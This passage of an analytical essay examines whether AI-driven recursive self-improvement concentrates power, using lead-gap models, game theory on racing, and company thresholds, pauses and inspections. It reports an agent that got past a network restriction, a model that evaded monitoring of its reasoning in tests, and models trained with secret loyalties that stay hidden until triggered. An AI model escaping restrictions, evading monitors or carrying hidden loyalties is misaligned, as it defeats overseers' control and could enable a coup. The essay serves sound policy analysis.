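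A finished defence then has to reach the people who need it. Axios reports that Mythos needed 31 minutes to write an attack on a publicly known Windows flaw. A company that takes a week to install the patch is exposed for most of that week to anyone with a comparable system. A browser maker can update most of its users quickly, but a hospital with old equipment may have to wait for its next maintenance period. Safety training has a similar problem when a model is free to download, since people who want the version without the new training can keep it.

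Protection is most likely to work for software that someone actively maintains, because AI can find the flaws and a central update can remove them. It is weakest against fraud, manipulation and addictive products, which target people. A bank can warn its customers about a new kind of fraudulent message, but it can't ensure that they act on the warning, and a criminal with a system that writes messages can change the message the same day.

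## Whether the capability concentrates

A hospital or a bank can defend itself with AI only if it can get systems about as good as the attacker's. Getting them is easier if dozens of organisations have strong service-building AI. If only one company has it, that company chooses who gets access, and the people who run it may have their own aims.

Drexler's report treats both concentration and wide distribution of the capability as possible. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, expects a few AI providers to dominate only if progress, or the work itself, comes in large lumps. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar warn that a few people who command AI workers could seize control of a state. All three could be right, because Drexler and Hanson ask how capability is spread among organisations, while a coup depends on who gives orders inside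 one of them.

### Many systems, perhaps few owners

Drexler considers it an idealization to imagine, as writers on AI safety used to, a powerful machine sealed in a box with people outside deciding whether to let it out. He finds it hard to picture more AI capability inside any one box than outside it, because AI research draws on many tools and many groups. Developers can also run many copies of the same software and train them on different data. A troublesome system would therefore have peers of similar ability that people could use to check it.

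This argument is about AI systems, not who owns them. One company could own the leading system, all comparable systems and the computers they run on. The world's total AI capability is also a poor guide to who can do the hardest work. A thousand ordinary chess players together don't play as well as a world champion, and a million AI office assistants may never find the training method that one research model finds.

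Research groups can each automate their own work without merging, but Drexler expects automation to increase the advantage of private tools and large corporate resources. If private tools drive steep acceleration, wide gaps could open between competitors, "effectively centralizing strong capabilities in a leader". The leader could still organise its research as a set of limited services, which would protect people from a system with aims of its own but not from the company that assigns the tasks.

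### How large the lumps are

Innovation is lumpy if a few big improvements account for most of the progress, rather than a steady series of small ones (Bergal 2019, *Robin Hanson on the futurist focus on AI*). Hanson has long argued that such big improvements are rare, so one small project is unlikely to leap past everyone else.

A simple model shows why the size of the lumps matters. Suppose two equally good laboratories each make *n* independent improvements a year on average, all of the same size. By luck, one will find more than the other. The typical difference after a year, as a share of a year's progress, is

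*√(2n) / n = √(2/n)*

If two equally capable laboratories each average 100 small improvements a year, luck typically puts one ahead by about 14 per cent of a year's progress, or less than two months. If they average four large improvements, the typical gap is about 71 per cent, or eight and a half months. Luck alone can give a laboratory a long lead when progress comes in a few large steps, but the lead lasts only if the other laboratory can't copy the improvement.

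In *How Lumpy AI Services?* (2019), Hanson points out that Drexler's case depends on a different claim, about how lumpy tasks are. A task is lumpy if dividing it among separate services would make the work much less efficient. Hanson thinks the critics who expect unified agents are in effect predicting large task lumps. He compares them with Marx and Engels, who expected capitalism to end in a few giant firms. Most scholars today do not expect even unregulated firms to grow that large.

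Economists call this the "make or buy" decision. A firm tends to make what it must coordinate closely with its main decisions or can't easily specify in a contract, and to buy the rest. The insurer can buy a claims sorter because it can describe one and test it. A laboratory would struggle to buy its next training method, because nobody can specify a discovery in advance and the supplier might also sell it to a competitor. By Hanson's own reasoning, then, AI research will probably stay inside large laboratories even if most AI services do not.

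Hanson also lists influences other than efficiency that make technology firms large, including patent pools, taxes and rules that apply to trade between firms but not within them, and the fixed cost of complying with regulation. A compliance cost of $20 million a year is 2 per cent of revenue for a company that earns $1 billion and half for one that earns $40 million. Safety rules can therefore cause the concentration that some of their supporters fear, unless the rules are lighter for small developers.

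Developments since 2019 have gone partly against Hanson. One foundation model now does work that he and Drexler expected many separate services to do, so the task lumps turned out to be large. But several companies each have such a model, which suggests that a broad system doesn't automatically give its owner a monopoly. Bergal reports that Hanson put human-level AI a century or more away, which she thinks explains much of his disagreement with people who worry about AI risk. That forecast now looks much too slow. His reasoning about lumps doesn't depend on the date, although a lump that arrives while AI is doing the research may be harder for others to match.

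### What holds a lead and what wears it away

AI systems that do research need chips both to run and to test their ideas, which favours the largest companies. A company with more customers can buy more chips and collects more private data on where its models fail. ETV Bharat reports that Anthropic is preparing to sell shares on the stock market, which would give it another way to pay for hardware.

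Internal deployment also gives a laboratory an advantage that its competitors can't immediately buy. If it uses a new model for research three months before releasing it, competitors spend those months working with older tools. Dean Ball, who writes on AI policy, expects each leading laboratory's effective workforce to grow from a few thousand to hundreds of thousands, nearly all of it AI. In *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, he writes that this will happen "almost entirely behind closed doors".

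Keeping a model private also prevents competitors from training on its answers. But a private model earns no revenue, and the chips running it for research can't serve customers. A company that needs revenue to buy its next chips can't keep its best model private for long. A government with a large budget, or a company funded by other products, could do so more easily.

Ideas spread when staff change jobs. Suppose a laboratory tries 20 training methods and one works. If an engineer who moves to a competitor remembers which one, the competitor can skip the other 19 experiments, even if she takes no files. Competitors also benefit from just knowing that something is possible. OpenAI previewed its first reasoning model in September 2024 without explaining in detail how it had trained the model. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model that anyone could download,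 and a paper on its methods.

Anthropic's redactions in METR's assessment are indirect evidence that competitors could copy at least some of its advantage, because the missing details could speed up other developers only if those developers could use them. That part of the advantage seems to be knowledge protected more by secrecy than by the difficulty of the work. However, Anthropic may have redacted more than it needed to, since it has commercial reasons to do so.

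Open models spread ready-to-use capabilities more widely than published papers do. A hospital can run one on its own computers without a leading laboratory's permission. But the hospital is using the product of someone else's research, and it may lack both the chips and the data to train a successor. Open models can therefore make AI services widely available even if few organizations are able to build the best ones.

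### A four-month lead

Suppose a follower is four months behind a leader when AI doubles the leader's pace. One unit of progress is what either laboratory achieved in a month before that. The table starts the follower at 0 and the leader at 4, and shows their positions a year later.

| What happens | Leader | Follower | Gap | When the leader was at the follower's present level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
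| Neither speeds up | 16 | 12 | 4 | 4 months ago |
| Only the leader doubles its pace | 28 | 12 | 16 | 8 months ago |
| The follower also doubles its pace, four months later | 28 | 20 | 8 | 4 months ago |

If only the leader speeds up, the gap keeps growing by one old-pace month every month. If the follower speeds up too, the gap stops growing at 8. In general, if both eventually work *g* times as fast and the follower makes the change *d* months after the leader, a lead that began at *d* months settles at

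*g × d*

The last column of the table shows why published lags can mislead. Analysts usually measure a lag as the time since the leader reached the follower's present level. When both laboratories double their pace, the measured lag is still four months at the end of the year, although the leader is now twice as far ahead in ability. When only the leader speeds up, the measured lag is eight months, but the follower, at its old pace, would need 16 months to reach the leader's present level.

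Copying can stop the gap from growing even if the follower never gets an equally good AI builder. Let the leader work at *g* times the follower's pace, and let the follower close a fraction *c* of the gap each month by copying. The gap *G* then settles where the gains from copying match the leader's extra progress:

*G = (g − 1) / c*

If the leader works twice as fast as the follower, and the follower closes a quarter of the gap each month by copying, the lead stays at four months. If secrecy halves the copying rate, the lead grows towards eight months. A laboratory can therefore extend its lead as much by keeping its methods private as by speeding up its research considerably.

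These examples assume that the pace doubles once. If AI keeps accelerating its own development, the returns to research determine whether a follower falls further behind or catches up. In the earlier feedback model with returns of 2, successive doublings of software efficiency take 12, 8.5, 6 and 4.2 months. A follower with a constant four-month delay starts with software roughly 80 per cent as efficient as the leader's, but by the fourth doubling its software is only about half as efficient. With returns of 0.5 and the same delay, the fourth doubling takes eight years, and the follower's software reaches about 97 per cent of the leader's efficiency.

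### What the measurements cover

Public evidence suggests that open models have stayed fairly close to the best closed ones. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that open models lagged by an average of about three months on its capabilities index. A year earlier, its researchers had found lags of 5 to 22 months on individual benchmarks. The two methods differ, so the lag may have shrunk less than these figures suggest. METR dates the start of Anthropic's acceleration to October 2025, so the later estimate is too early to show whether followers have sped up as well.

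These lags come from comparing released models on tests with clear answers. A developer can train an open model heavily on such tests, and it may do worse on unfamiliar work. Lags also differ between skills. A program can usually check whether a hacking task succeeded, which makes hacking easy to train for. An open model could therefore be a few months behind at hacking and much further behind at choosing research ideas.

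A small difference in test scores can also hide a large difference in practice. Ball describes a rule of thumb in which ten times the computing power improves a system's reliability from 90 to 99 per cent, and another tenfold increase improves it to 99.9. Suppose a follower's AI agent completes each step of a project correctly 99 per cent of the time and the leader's does so 99.9 per cent of the time. For a project of 100 steps in which any error is fatal, their chances of success are

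*0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37 per cent*

*0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 90 per cent*

Agents that can notice and repair their own mistakes would narrow this difference. The difference would still matter most in long research projects, which a laboratory needs AI to carry out if it wants to speed up its own progress.

METR's access to Anthropic gives a rare view of what a company has not released. 新智元's *Anthropic最强Model 4首次曝光！RSI狂飙2倍速* (2026), a Chinese article in a sensational style, reports scores from METR's assessment. The unreleased Model 4 scored 178.6 on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index, compared with 174.5 for the public Opus 5.5 and 172.5 for Mythos 5.1. Someone who compared only public models in October would have underestimated Anthropic by about four points.

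Part of that difference is the normal delay between training a model and selling it. Model 4 finished training only in September or October. The Indian Express reports that METR also learned of a 2022 model that Anthropic never released, so the company has held a model back before. The scores don't show how far Anthropic leads its competitors, because METR's assessment covered only Anthropic.

Internal use can widen AI companies' advantage even when the public has the same models. Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes, notes that these companies have better models than the public does and also run them with far more computing power. A laboratory that can afford thousands of attempts at a problem has more access to AI than a researcher who can afford one, even if both use the same version.

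Computing power for AI is already concentrated by sector and country. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), Konstantin Pilz and colleagues found that companies owned about 80 per cent of the computing power in their sample of large AI clusters, up from 40 per cent in 2019. About three quarters of the sample's computing power was in the United States and 15 per cent was in China. They estimated that the sample covered only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's total, and it would leave out clusters whose owners don't disclose them.

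Shares of computing power also leave out how well each owner uses it. According to Ball, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei has said that a laboratory's own research makes its computing power go about four times as far each year. At that rate, a four-month lead in methods is worth

*4^(1/3) ≈ 1.6*

times as many chips. A country or company with 60 per cent more hardware could only match a competitor that had kept four months of research secret. Ownership also differs from use. A cloud company may own a cluster and rent all of it to one laboratory, or divide it among thousands of customers.

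The measurements are more consistent with a small group of leaders than with a single leader. Both Anthropic and OpenAI report that AI does a growing part of their research, and trailing developers have reproduced earlier advances within months. But nearly all public comparisons leave out unreleased models, where a growing lead would appear first.

### Supercapabilities and superpowers

A laboratory can have abilities far beyond anything that exists today and still have no great advantage over its rivals. Drexler calls abilities that are enormous by present standards "supercapabilities". He distinguishes them from Bostrom's "superpowers", which require an agent to exceed everyone else combined and so may never arise.

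Suppose a country's AI systems can find 1,000 serious software flaws a week. If 20 other countries can each find 100, they have twice its capacity between them, and it has no hacking superpower. With the same technology, it would have ten times their combined capacity if each of them could find only five. So a newspaper report that a model "can break into almost anything" doesn't show that its owner can dominate others, since their defenders may have a similar model.

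Drexler's distinction removes a common error, but the comparison with everyone else combined can be too demanding. If the 20 countries distrust one another and keep the flaws they find to themselves, the leading country could overpower them one at a time without ever exceeding their combined capacity. The comparison can also be too lenient, because a leader with ten times the combined capacity may gain little against an opponent whose most important systems have no connection to the outside.

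He accepts that AI research could create superpowers. AI that speeds up AI development could open a large gap between the first and second competitors, and that gap could extend to strategy, hacking and economic production. Whether this happens depends on the path of development and partly on people's choices. The four-month example includes one such choice, in which a leader that sells access to its best builder gives up some of its lead for revenue.

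### From a market lead to a decisive advantage

A company leads a market when customers prefer its products or pay more for them. The insurer might choose the leader's builder because it makes fewer mistakes with photographs. Such sales give the leader profits and influence, and may drive weaker competitors out of business. But the insurer can still switch if the price rises too far, and courts and tax authorities can still enforce the law against the leader.

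To gain a decisive military or political advantage, the leader must do something that others can't resist, and do it before they catch up. An eight-month lead helps little in designing a warship that takes six years to build, because rivals will have the same design ability long before the ship sails. The same lead could be decisive in hacking, where an attack may take hours.

The need for physical production slows how quickly research turns into power. An AI system may design a better drone overnight, but someone still has to obtain the motors, build the drones and train people to use them. A government that already has factories and an army can do this much faster than an AI company. This makes a decisive advantage more likely to belong to a state, or to a company working closely with one, at least until AI and robots can run most of the supply chain.

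Other powers may also act before the lead becomes decisive. Drexler argues that any attempt to take control of the world, whether open or hidden, would be hard to make without provoking effective opposition in advance. This offers some protection when others can see the leader's progress. But rivals who believe, rightly or wrongly, that they are about to lose also have a reason to attack early. Secret internal models make rivals more likely to miss a decisive lead or to fear one that doesn't exist, because outsiders must guess whether the leader is four months ahead or 16.

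Ball explains by analogy how an acceleration could go unnoticed. A person at the roadside may see no difference between a car travelling at 200 miles an hour and one travelling at 300. Governments with access to test results should be better able to detect an acceleration, but they would need results from unreleased models to detect it in time.

### Control by a few insiders

People who seize power have usually needed help from many others. Soldiers must obey, officials must issue orders and engineers must keep the electricity on. Any of them can refuse, delay or warn someone. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that AI could remove this protection by doing the work of the people who might refuse.

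Suppose a plot requires 50 people, and each independently has a 5 per cent chance of exposing it. The chance that at least one does so is

*1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 92 per cent*

If AI does most of the work and the plot needs only three people, the chance that one of them exposes it falls to about 14 per cent. This figure assumes that conspirators act independently, which real ones do not, since fear or loyalty can silence a whole group at once. Even so, a plot that needs fewer people is less likely to be exposed.

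Davidson and colleagues describe several ways a small group could get such help. A head of state could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems that obey only the head of state. Someone at an AI company could train a model with a secret loyalty, so that it behaves normally until that person gives it an order. Senior staff could also keep the best systems for themselves and use them for hacking, weapons design or political strategy before anyone outside the company knows they exist.

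A secret loyalty is harder to remove when AI systems build other AI systems. If a disloyal model writes training data for its successor or reviews the successor's code, it may pass the loyalty on. The experiments in which models picked up preferences from lists of numbers show that traits can pass between models through training data, although a liking for one kind of animal is much simpler than a plan to help one person seize power. Nobody has shown that such a loyalty would survive several generations of training.

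This danger remains even if Drexler is right about agents. He found it reassuring that leaders will want to keep strategic decisions for themselves, but in a coup a leader's unwillingness to give up power is the problem. Obedient services with limited tasks would suit the plotters well, because each can do its task without information about what the others are for.

The argument is weaker on how an AI company's managers would turn control of AI systems into control of a state. They don't command an army, and the government can cut the power to their computers. They would first have to gain influence over military systems, blackmail or persuade officials, or make the state depend on their services. A head of state already has legal authority and armed forces, so a coup would probably be easier from within government. The danger from company insiders grows if armed forces buy AI systems from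 one supplier and can't check them for hidden loyalties.

This risk can be high even in a market that looks healthy. Three companies might compete hard for the insurer's business while, in each of them, five people can give orders to 100,000 AI workers. The usual measures of market concentration would not show how few people have that control. An investigator would have to find out who can change a model's instructions, whether anyone else sees the change, and which systems only senior staff can use.

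### How many developers would be safest

Governments can supervise three developers more closely than 30. Inspectors can learn how each one works, and there are fewer places to steal a model from. Each additional developer also raises the chance of a serious failure. If each independently has a 1 per cent chance of one in a year, the chance of at least one is about 2 per cent with two developers and 18 per cent with 20.

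But the other developers may be able to contain a failure. Suppose that two developers would fail to contain half of all serious failures, because the only other developer has too few resources or the same weakness. If 20 developers would fail to contain 5 per cent, the annual chance of an uncontained failure is

*two developers: 2% × 0.5 = 1%*

*20 developers: 18% × 0.05 = 0.9%*

The two arrangements are then about equally risky. If 20 developers would fail to contain 10 per cent, having only two is clearly safer. These figures are invented, but they show that the choice depends on how much can be contained. Defenders with systems as good as the attacker's may be able to contain a hostile agent that spreads through computer networks. They can do much less once someone has released a dangerous biological virus, so limiting the number of possible sources matters more for that kind of harm.

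A clear leader also has time to be careful. A company with an eight-month lead can spend two weeks testing a new model and still be far ahead, while one with a two-week lead would no longer be ahead. But the leader may instead use all of that time to build the next model, especially if it can't tell how close its rivals are.

Drexler mentions a different use of decentralisation, in which organisations hold complementary capabilities and depend on one another. For example, one could run the computers, another could hold the training methods and a third could control the tests for release. None could produce a new model alone, so a few insiders who wanted to produce one would have to win over people in all three. Each organisation would also have a reason to watch the others.

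Such a division would be hard to maintain for the reason Hanson gives for large firms. Training and testing require close coordination, and contracts can't cover everything that may go wrong. The organisation with the training methods would save time by buying its own computers and writing its own tests. That time becomes more valuable as AI development speeds up.

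## Choices open to companies and states

A laboratory that could let AI build its own successors has to decide whether to do so before it knows what its rivals will do. If the process goes badly, it may also harm those who waited. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), by the computer scientist and game theorist Vincent Conitzer, analyses this decision. At an AI safety meeting he attended in October, some participants called the situation a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player gains by acting selfishly but both end up worse off if both do so. Others rejected the comparison.

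### When each player starts and when each waits

In Conitzer's game, two players each choose whether to start recursive self-improvement. Starting is worth 1 to the player who starts and nothing to the other. Each process that starts also causes expected damage of *r* to both players. Expected damage is the chance of harm multiplied by its size, so a 10 per cent chance of losing 7.5 times the benefit gives an *r* of 0.75. In each cell of the table, player A's result comes first.

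| | B starts | B waits |
|---|---|---|
| A starts | 1 − 2*r*, 1 − 2*r* | 1 − *r*, −*r* |
| A waits | −*r*, 1 − *r* | 0, 0 |

Whatever B does, starting changes A's result by

*1 − r*

Each player therefore starts if *r* is below 1, but both starting is better for them than both waiting only if *r* is below one half. Conitzer works through three values of *r*.

| Expected damage | Both start | Only one starts | What happens |
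|---|---|---|---|
| *r* = 1/4 | 1/2 each | 3/4 for the starter, −1/4 for the other | Both start, and both gain |
| *r* = 3/4 | −1/2 each | 1/4 for the starter, −3/4 for the other | Both start, though both would prefer that neither did |
| *r* = 3/2 | −2 each | −1/2 for the starter, −3/2 for the other | Both wait |

Only the middle row is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Most people at the meeting would have put *r* well above 3/2, and a player who agrees with them has no reason to start even if the other player starts.

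That changes if the two dangers overlap. Suppose that recursive self-improvement either always ends in catastrophe or never does, and nobody knows which. A second process then adds no danger, so each player gets *1 − r* if both start. If *r* is 3/2, A loses 1/2 by starting, whatever B does. If A waits, it loses nothing when B also waits, but 3/2 when B starts. So each player does best by doing the same as the other.

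Conitzer compares this to two tenants who like candles and share a house that may be extremely flammable. Neither would light a candle if the other didn't. But once one has, the house will burn or not regardless of what the other does, so the other may as well light one too and enjoy it. Conitzer finds it odd that anyone would end up in this situation, and suggests habit as the reason. The tenants have always lit small candles safely, and they keep lighting candles when the shop has only large ones.

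In this version, A's choice depends on how likely it thinks B is to start. Waiting is better if that probability is below

*1 − 1/r*

If *r* is 3/2, A should wait only if it thinks the chance that B will start is below one third. If *r* is 10, A should wait even if it thinks that chance is 85 per cent. Distrust is therefore most likely to cause a race among people who think the danger is only slightly greater than the benefit.

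Conitzer expects the dangers of two processes to overlap partly. If the second process adds a fraction *s* of the danger of the first, starting a second process after a rival has begun is worthwhile only when *s × r* is below 1. When *r* is 3/2, *s* must be below two thirds.

The game also leaves out the fear of falling behind. Suppose a player who waits while the other starts loses an extra 1, perhaps because the other comes to dominate the market or the battlefield. Even if the dangers add up fully and *r* is 3/2, joining a rival now improves a player's result from −2.5 to −2. Starting first still lowers a player's result by 1/2. Two players who would both rather wait can then race because each expects the other to start.

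### Whether leaders will keep the decision

Starting recursive self-improvement looks like the kind of strategic decision that Drexler expected leaders to keep for themselves even under competition, and a board could spend a month making it.

But the pressure to automate research may decide the matter before the board considers it. If a laboratory hands ten small tasks to AI and each handover speeds up research by 7 per cent, the pace roughly doubles, though no single handover looks strategic. Bodkin and colleagues cite a scale of AI adoption by Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code. He places Anthropic on the third step and says it is pushing towards the fourth, at which Claude starts most of the agents itself and people "steer by intent and monitor by exception".

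Leaders can also lose the ability to evaluate decisions they still have the authority to make. Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, writes that his colleagues increasingly depend on models "even to perceive the world" and that he barely looks at raw code. Conitzer describes a judge who is deciding on bail and sees that a computer has labelled the defendant "high-risk". If experienced judges hesitate to overrule a simple program on a familiar question, executives will find it harder to overrule a very capable AI that argues its successor is safe.

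Drexler's claim therefore holds better for decisions about how to use AI than for the decision to let AI build AI. Leaders will probably still choose which products to sell and which governments to work with. To keep control of the research as well, they would have to set a limit on automation in advance.

### Thresholds that companies set for themselves

Conitzer treats starting as pressing a button, though he says there may be no such moment in reality. He adds that people could create one by defining a clear red line, as Anthropic and OpenAI have each tried to do.

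Anthropic's line is in the version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that took effect in July 2026. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, it has two conditions:

1. Anthropic observes or expects overall progress in capabilities at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research.
2. The increase is plausibly due to AI automating the research, as opposed to faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

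The first condition depends on the choice of baseline. If an index of ability rose 10 points in an average year but 13 in the best sustained stretch, the company would have to reach 26 points, not 20. The second condition is easier to meet than it may look. "Plausibly" doesn't require AI to have caused all of a doubling, so the condition could still be met if Anthropic argued that AI caused only part of it.

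Rodriguez explains that Anthropic plans to make its models harder to steal and to monitor everything in its own AI development by the time it crosses the threshold. Crossing it does not in itself mean stopping. Anthropic wrote in the filing for its share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two levels for AI self-improvement, High and Critical. A model is High if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. It is Critical if it can fully automate AI research. One sign of that would be OpenAI sustaining, for several months, a pace that delivers a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024. OpenAI's upper threshold is therefore about five times the earlier pace and Anthropic's is twice, though the two baselines differ.

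On 17 November 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and a second model, GPT-6.2 Sol. Its system card, the safety document that accompanies a release, rates Astra High for self-improvement and puts Sol below that level, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports. Astra is the first model with this rating that OpenAI has offered to the public. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, lists the tests behind the rating. The models had to:

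- find out why real OpenAI experiments had failed;
- write faster code for an OpenAI chip;
- cut the time needed to train a small language model;
- improve a model that was already trained;
- compete on standard machine-learning problems.

These are mostly tasks a computer can mark, so Naam's objection to neat benchmarks applies to them too. Mowshowitz thinks they are good enough only when combined with experience of using the model inside the company.

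The argument for company thresholds is that the developer has the best information and can act on it within days. For example, OpenAI slowed work on an earlier Astra model while it strengthened protections, after tests showed dangerous hacking ability (Campus Technology, *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold*, 2026). The weakness is that the same company sets the threshold, measures how close it is to reaching it and can change it. The company can also miss its own failures. In its August Risk Report, Anthropic disclosed a gap in one of its misuse classifiers that it had overlooked for eleven months, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

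Even sympathetic experts doubt that anyone can draw good red lines. Bodkin and colleagues cite a survey of 25 AI researchers, 14 of whom ranked automated AI research as a serious or primary risk. Several were sceptical of red lines, and one said that the more concrete a red line becomes, the less it relates to the abstract danger of an intelligence explosion.

### What METR made of Anthropic's reports

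METR has twice reviewed what Anthropic says about this risk. In May 2026, it reviewed the February Risk Report, in which Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence for it inadequate.

Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its staff. METR thought the survey was weak evidence because the sample was small, the questions were coarse and earlier research had shown that people estimate such things badly. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". More importantly, it had not considered that AI could speed up research a great deal before fully automating it. METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic based on the report alone, but agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests of Opus 4.6. The updated version, *Review of "Risks from automated R&D"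 section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, keeps METR's verdict on the evidence.

The July policy addresses the point about acceleration because its threshold is based on the pace of progress and can be reached before full automation. In its November review, METR again accepted that the risk was low but was not sure that the July models were still below the threshold.

Both reviews suggest that the conclusions about current danger were sound but the reasoning was less so. That is tolerable while the danger is low, but a company that relies on weak reasoning may keep concluding that the danger is low after it has risen.

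### Slowing down together

In the middle row of Conitzer's table, both players would gain from a promise to wait, but each could gain 1/4 by secretly breaking it. Suppose that the other player discovers the cheating with probability *p*, early enough to start as well. The cheat can then expect

*(1 − p) × 1/4 − p × 1/2*

This is negative once *p* exceeds one third, so the promise can hold even if inspectors miss most violations. The threat is also believable, because a player who finds the other has started does better by joining in. But carrying out the threat makes everyone less safe, so a fine or the loss of access to chips would be a better punishment.

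In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on all leading laboratories to slow down together. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, while President Trump and Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, disagreed. The rivals' support suggests that they also see themselves as worse off in a race, but it has not yet produced a joint pause. Anthropic finished training its Model 4 in September or October, at about the time of the call. This is consistent with Amodei's request for a joint slowdown, but it shows that such a call changes little until others commit to it.

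OpenAI paused one kind of training on its own for two weeks in August. After an agent got past a network restriction on 20 September, OpenAI halted training and testing of its most capable models for 11 days, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家, in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. It also held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which was not good enough at staying within its authorisation. OpenAI resumed training after cutting the models off from the internet, and the next version went on sale days before Anthropic's expected stock market debut, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports.

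Governments also acted. Six technology companies signed a White House accord in September, the Associated Press reported, and Axios reported on a new dialogue between the United States and China.

| Step | What it commits anyone to do | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei's call, September | Nothing until laboratories agree on terms | Nobody |
| OpenAI's pauses, August and September | OpenAI stopped some of its own work and chose when to resume | OpenAI |
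| White House accord, September | The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee | No court, because the accord is voluntary |
| US–China dialogue, September | The governments agreed to talk and to set up a channel for AI incidents | Neither side |
| OpenAI's essay, November | Nothing, since it only proposes shared limits | Nobody |

The pauses affected AI development most directly, though each bound only the company that chose it. OpenAI used its pause to rebuild its research systems and install a control that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. A company can defend a pause to investors more easily when it has a task like this to finish.

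A joint slowdown also needs a condition for ending it. At the October meeting, Conitzer joined a working group that tried to list the conditions under which recursive self-improvement would make sense. Its suggestions ranged from repairing security flaws in software to making sure the AI wouldn't take over most of the universe with space probes. He thinks the suggestions varied so much because some people imagined the outcome as a stronger version of today's AI, others as AI running its own factories, and others as AI whose thinking people could not follow at all.

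OpenAI's essay of 30 November offers a more practical condition. Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026) reports that the company wants developers to show sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. It would base the thresholds mainly on perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. To pass the first, a developer would have to show that people can still monitor its models.

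Perplexity is easy to measure, but two laboratories can compare results only if they use the same text and correct for differences in how their models split it into tokens. A laboratory can also make a model much better at research without changing its perplexity, by giving it more tools and time. The condition about monitoring may matter sooner. Two weeks before the essay, OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra evaded monitoring of its written reasoning better than GPT-6 Astra did in some tests.

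### Letting outsiders inspect

OpenAI complains that it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards. Inspections could provide that information. They could also help detect participants who break an agreement to slow down together, which such an agreement needs in order to work.

Inspectors gained much better access during 2026. Early in the year, METR ran a pilot study of the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally, published as *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on the company's internal version of the document. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but removed nothing. METR saw far more for its November assessment, which Anthropic heavily redacted.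 Better access can leave the public with less to check, because inspectors see more that a company wants to keep secret.

OpenAI has begun a similar programme with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out terms for a secure on-site workplace, talks with employees, conflicts of interest, disputes and publication.

A company can still choose these inspectors, limit their questions and end the arrangement, and it faces no penalty if it refuses all inspection. Bodkin and colleagues mention a proposal by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark under which governments would license private inspectors and require developers to use them. An inspector who could lose a licence for leniency would have a reason to be strict. But licensing would not give inspectors staff who understand the research as well as the company's own, or protect the secrets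 that inspectors carry from one company to the next.

Inspections also need to check whether the people who approve new models understand what they are approving. An auditor may confirm that a company has an approval procedure without learning this. Comprehension audits would test it, but no company has agreed to them.

### Limiting computing power

One option is to restrict large computing clusters, since AI systems need computing power to train good models, and chips are easier to track than ideas. Conitzer asked an ordinary AI assistant to train a language model from scratch, and it did so without further help. The resulting model was poor, mainly because the assistant had so little computing power.

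Bodkin and colleagues describe a 2026 proposal by Eli Lifland and others that would cap the computing power a company may use to make models more capable. It would also require a waiting period before a company may use a new model for AI research. The waiting period is the more unusual idea, and it slows the feedback loop proportionally more as AI speeds up development. If a laboratory needs four months to develop each model, a two-month wait before using it to develop the next makes the cycle 50% longer, whereas the same wait would double the cycle if development took only two months.

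| | Without the waiting period | With a two-month wait |
|---|---|---|
| Development takes 4 months | 3 models a year | 2 models a year |
| AI cuts development to 2 months | 6 models a year | 3 models a year |
| Development becomes almost instant | No limit | 6 models a year |

Halving the development time doubles the pace if there is no wait, but raises it by only half if there is one. In practice, the laboratory would keep working with its older models during the wait, so the wait would slow it less than the table suggests. It would still guarantee two months in which outsiders could examine a model before it helps to build another.

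A cap on computing power weakens over time. If research methods become three times as efficient each year, a laboratory can do nine times as much with the same chips after two years. Officials would have to lower the cap repeatedly, and companies would have a growing reason to resist. Officials would also have to distinguish capabilities research from safety research, though the same experiment can serve both. And a government can't cap a cluster it doesn't know about, or one in a country that has refused to take part.

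### Going ahead because a rival will

A careful developer may believe that a careless one will start anyway. The careful developer's best argument for going first is that it could reach strong AI safely and use its lead to protect everyone, including by stopping the careless one.

Suppose the careful developer's process would cause expected damage of 1.2 and the careless developer's would cause 3, while starting is still worth 1. The careful developer thinks there is a 50% chance that its careless rival will start if left alone.

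| What the careful developer does | Its expected result |
|---|---|
| Waits | −1.5 |
| Starts, and this stops the rival | −0.2 |
| Starts, and this makes the rival start too | −3.2 |

Starting is better only if it has more than about a 57 per cent chance of stopping the rival. In the September discussions, nobody explained how an AI company would stop a foreign government or a well-funded competitor. Provoking them is easier, because they can see a leading company's progress in its products and its staff talk to people elsewhere.

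The figures also depend on each developer's opinion of itself. If each thinks it is the careful one, both will use this argument and start. Of the options open to companies, this one depends most on accurate knowledge of the rival, which is hard for a company to get during a race.

### Laws that begin at release

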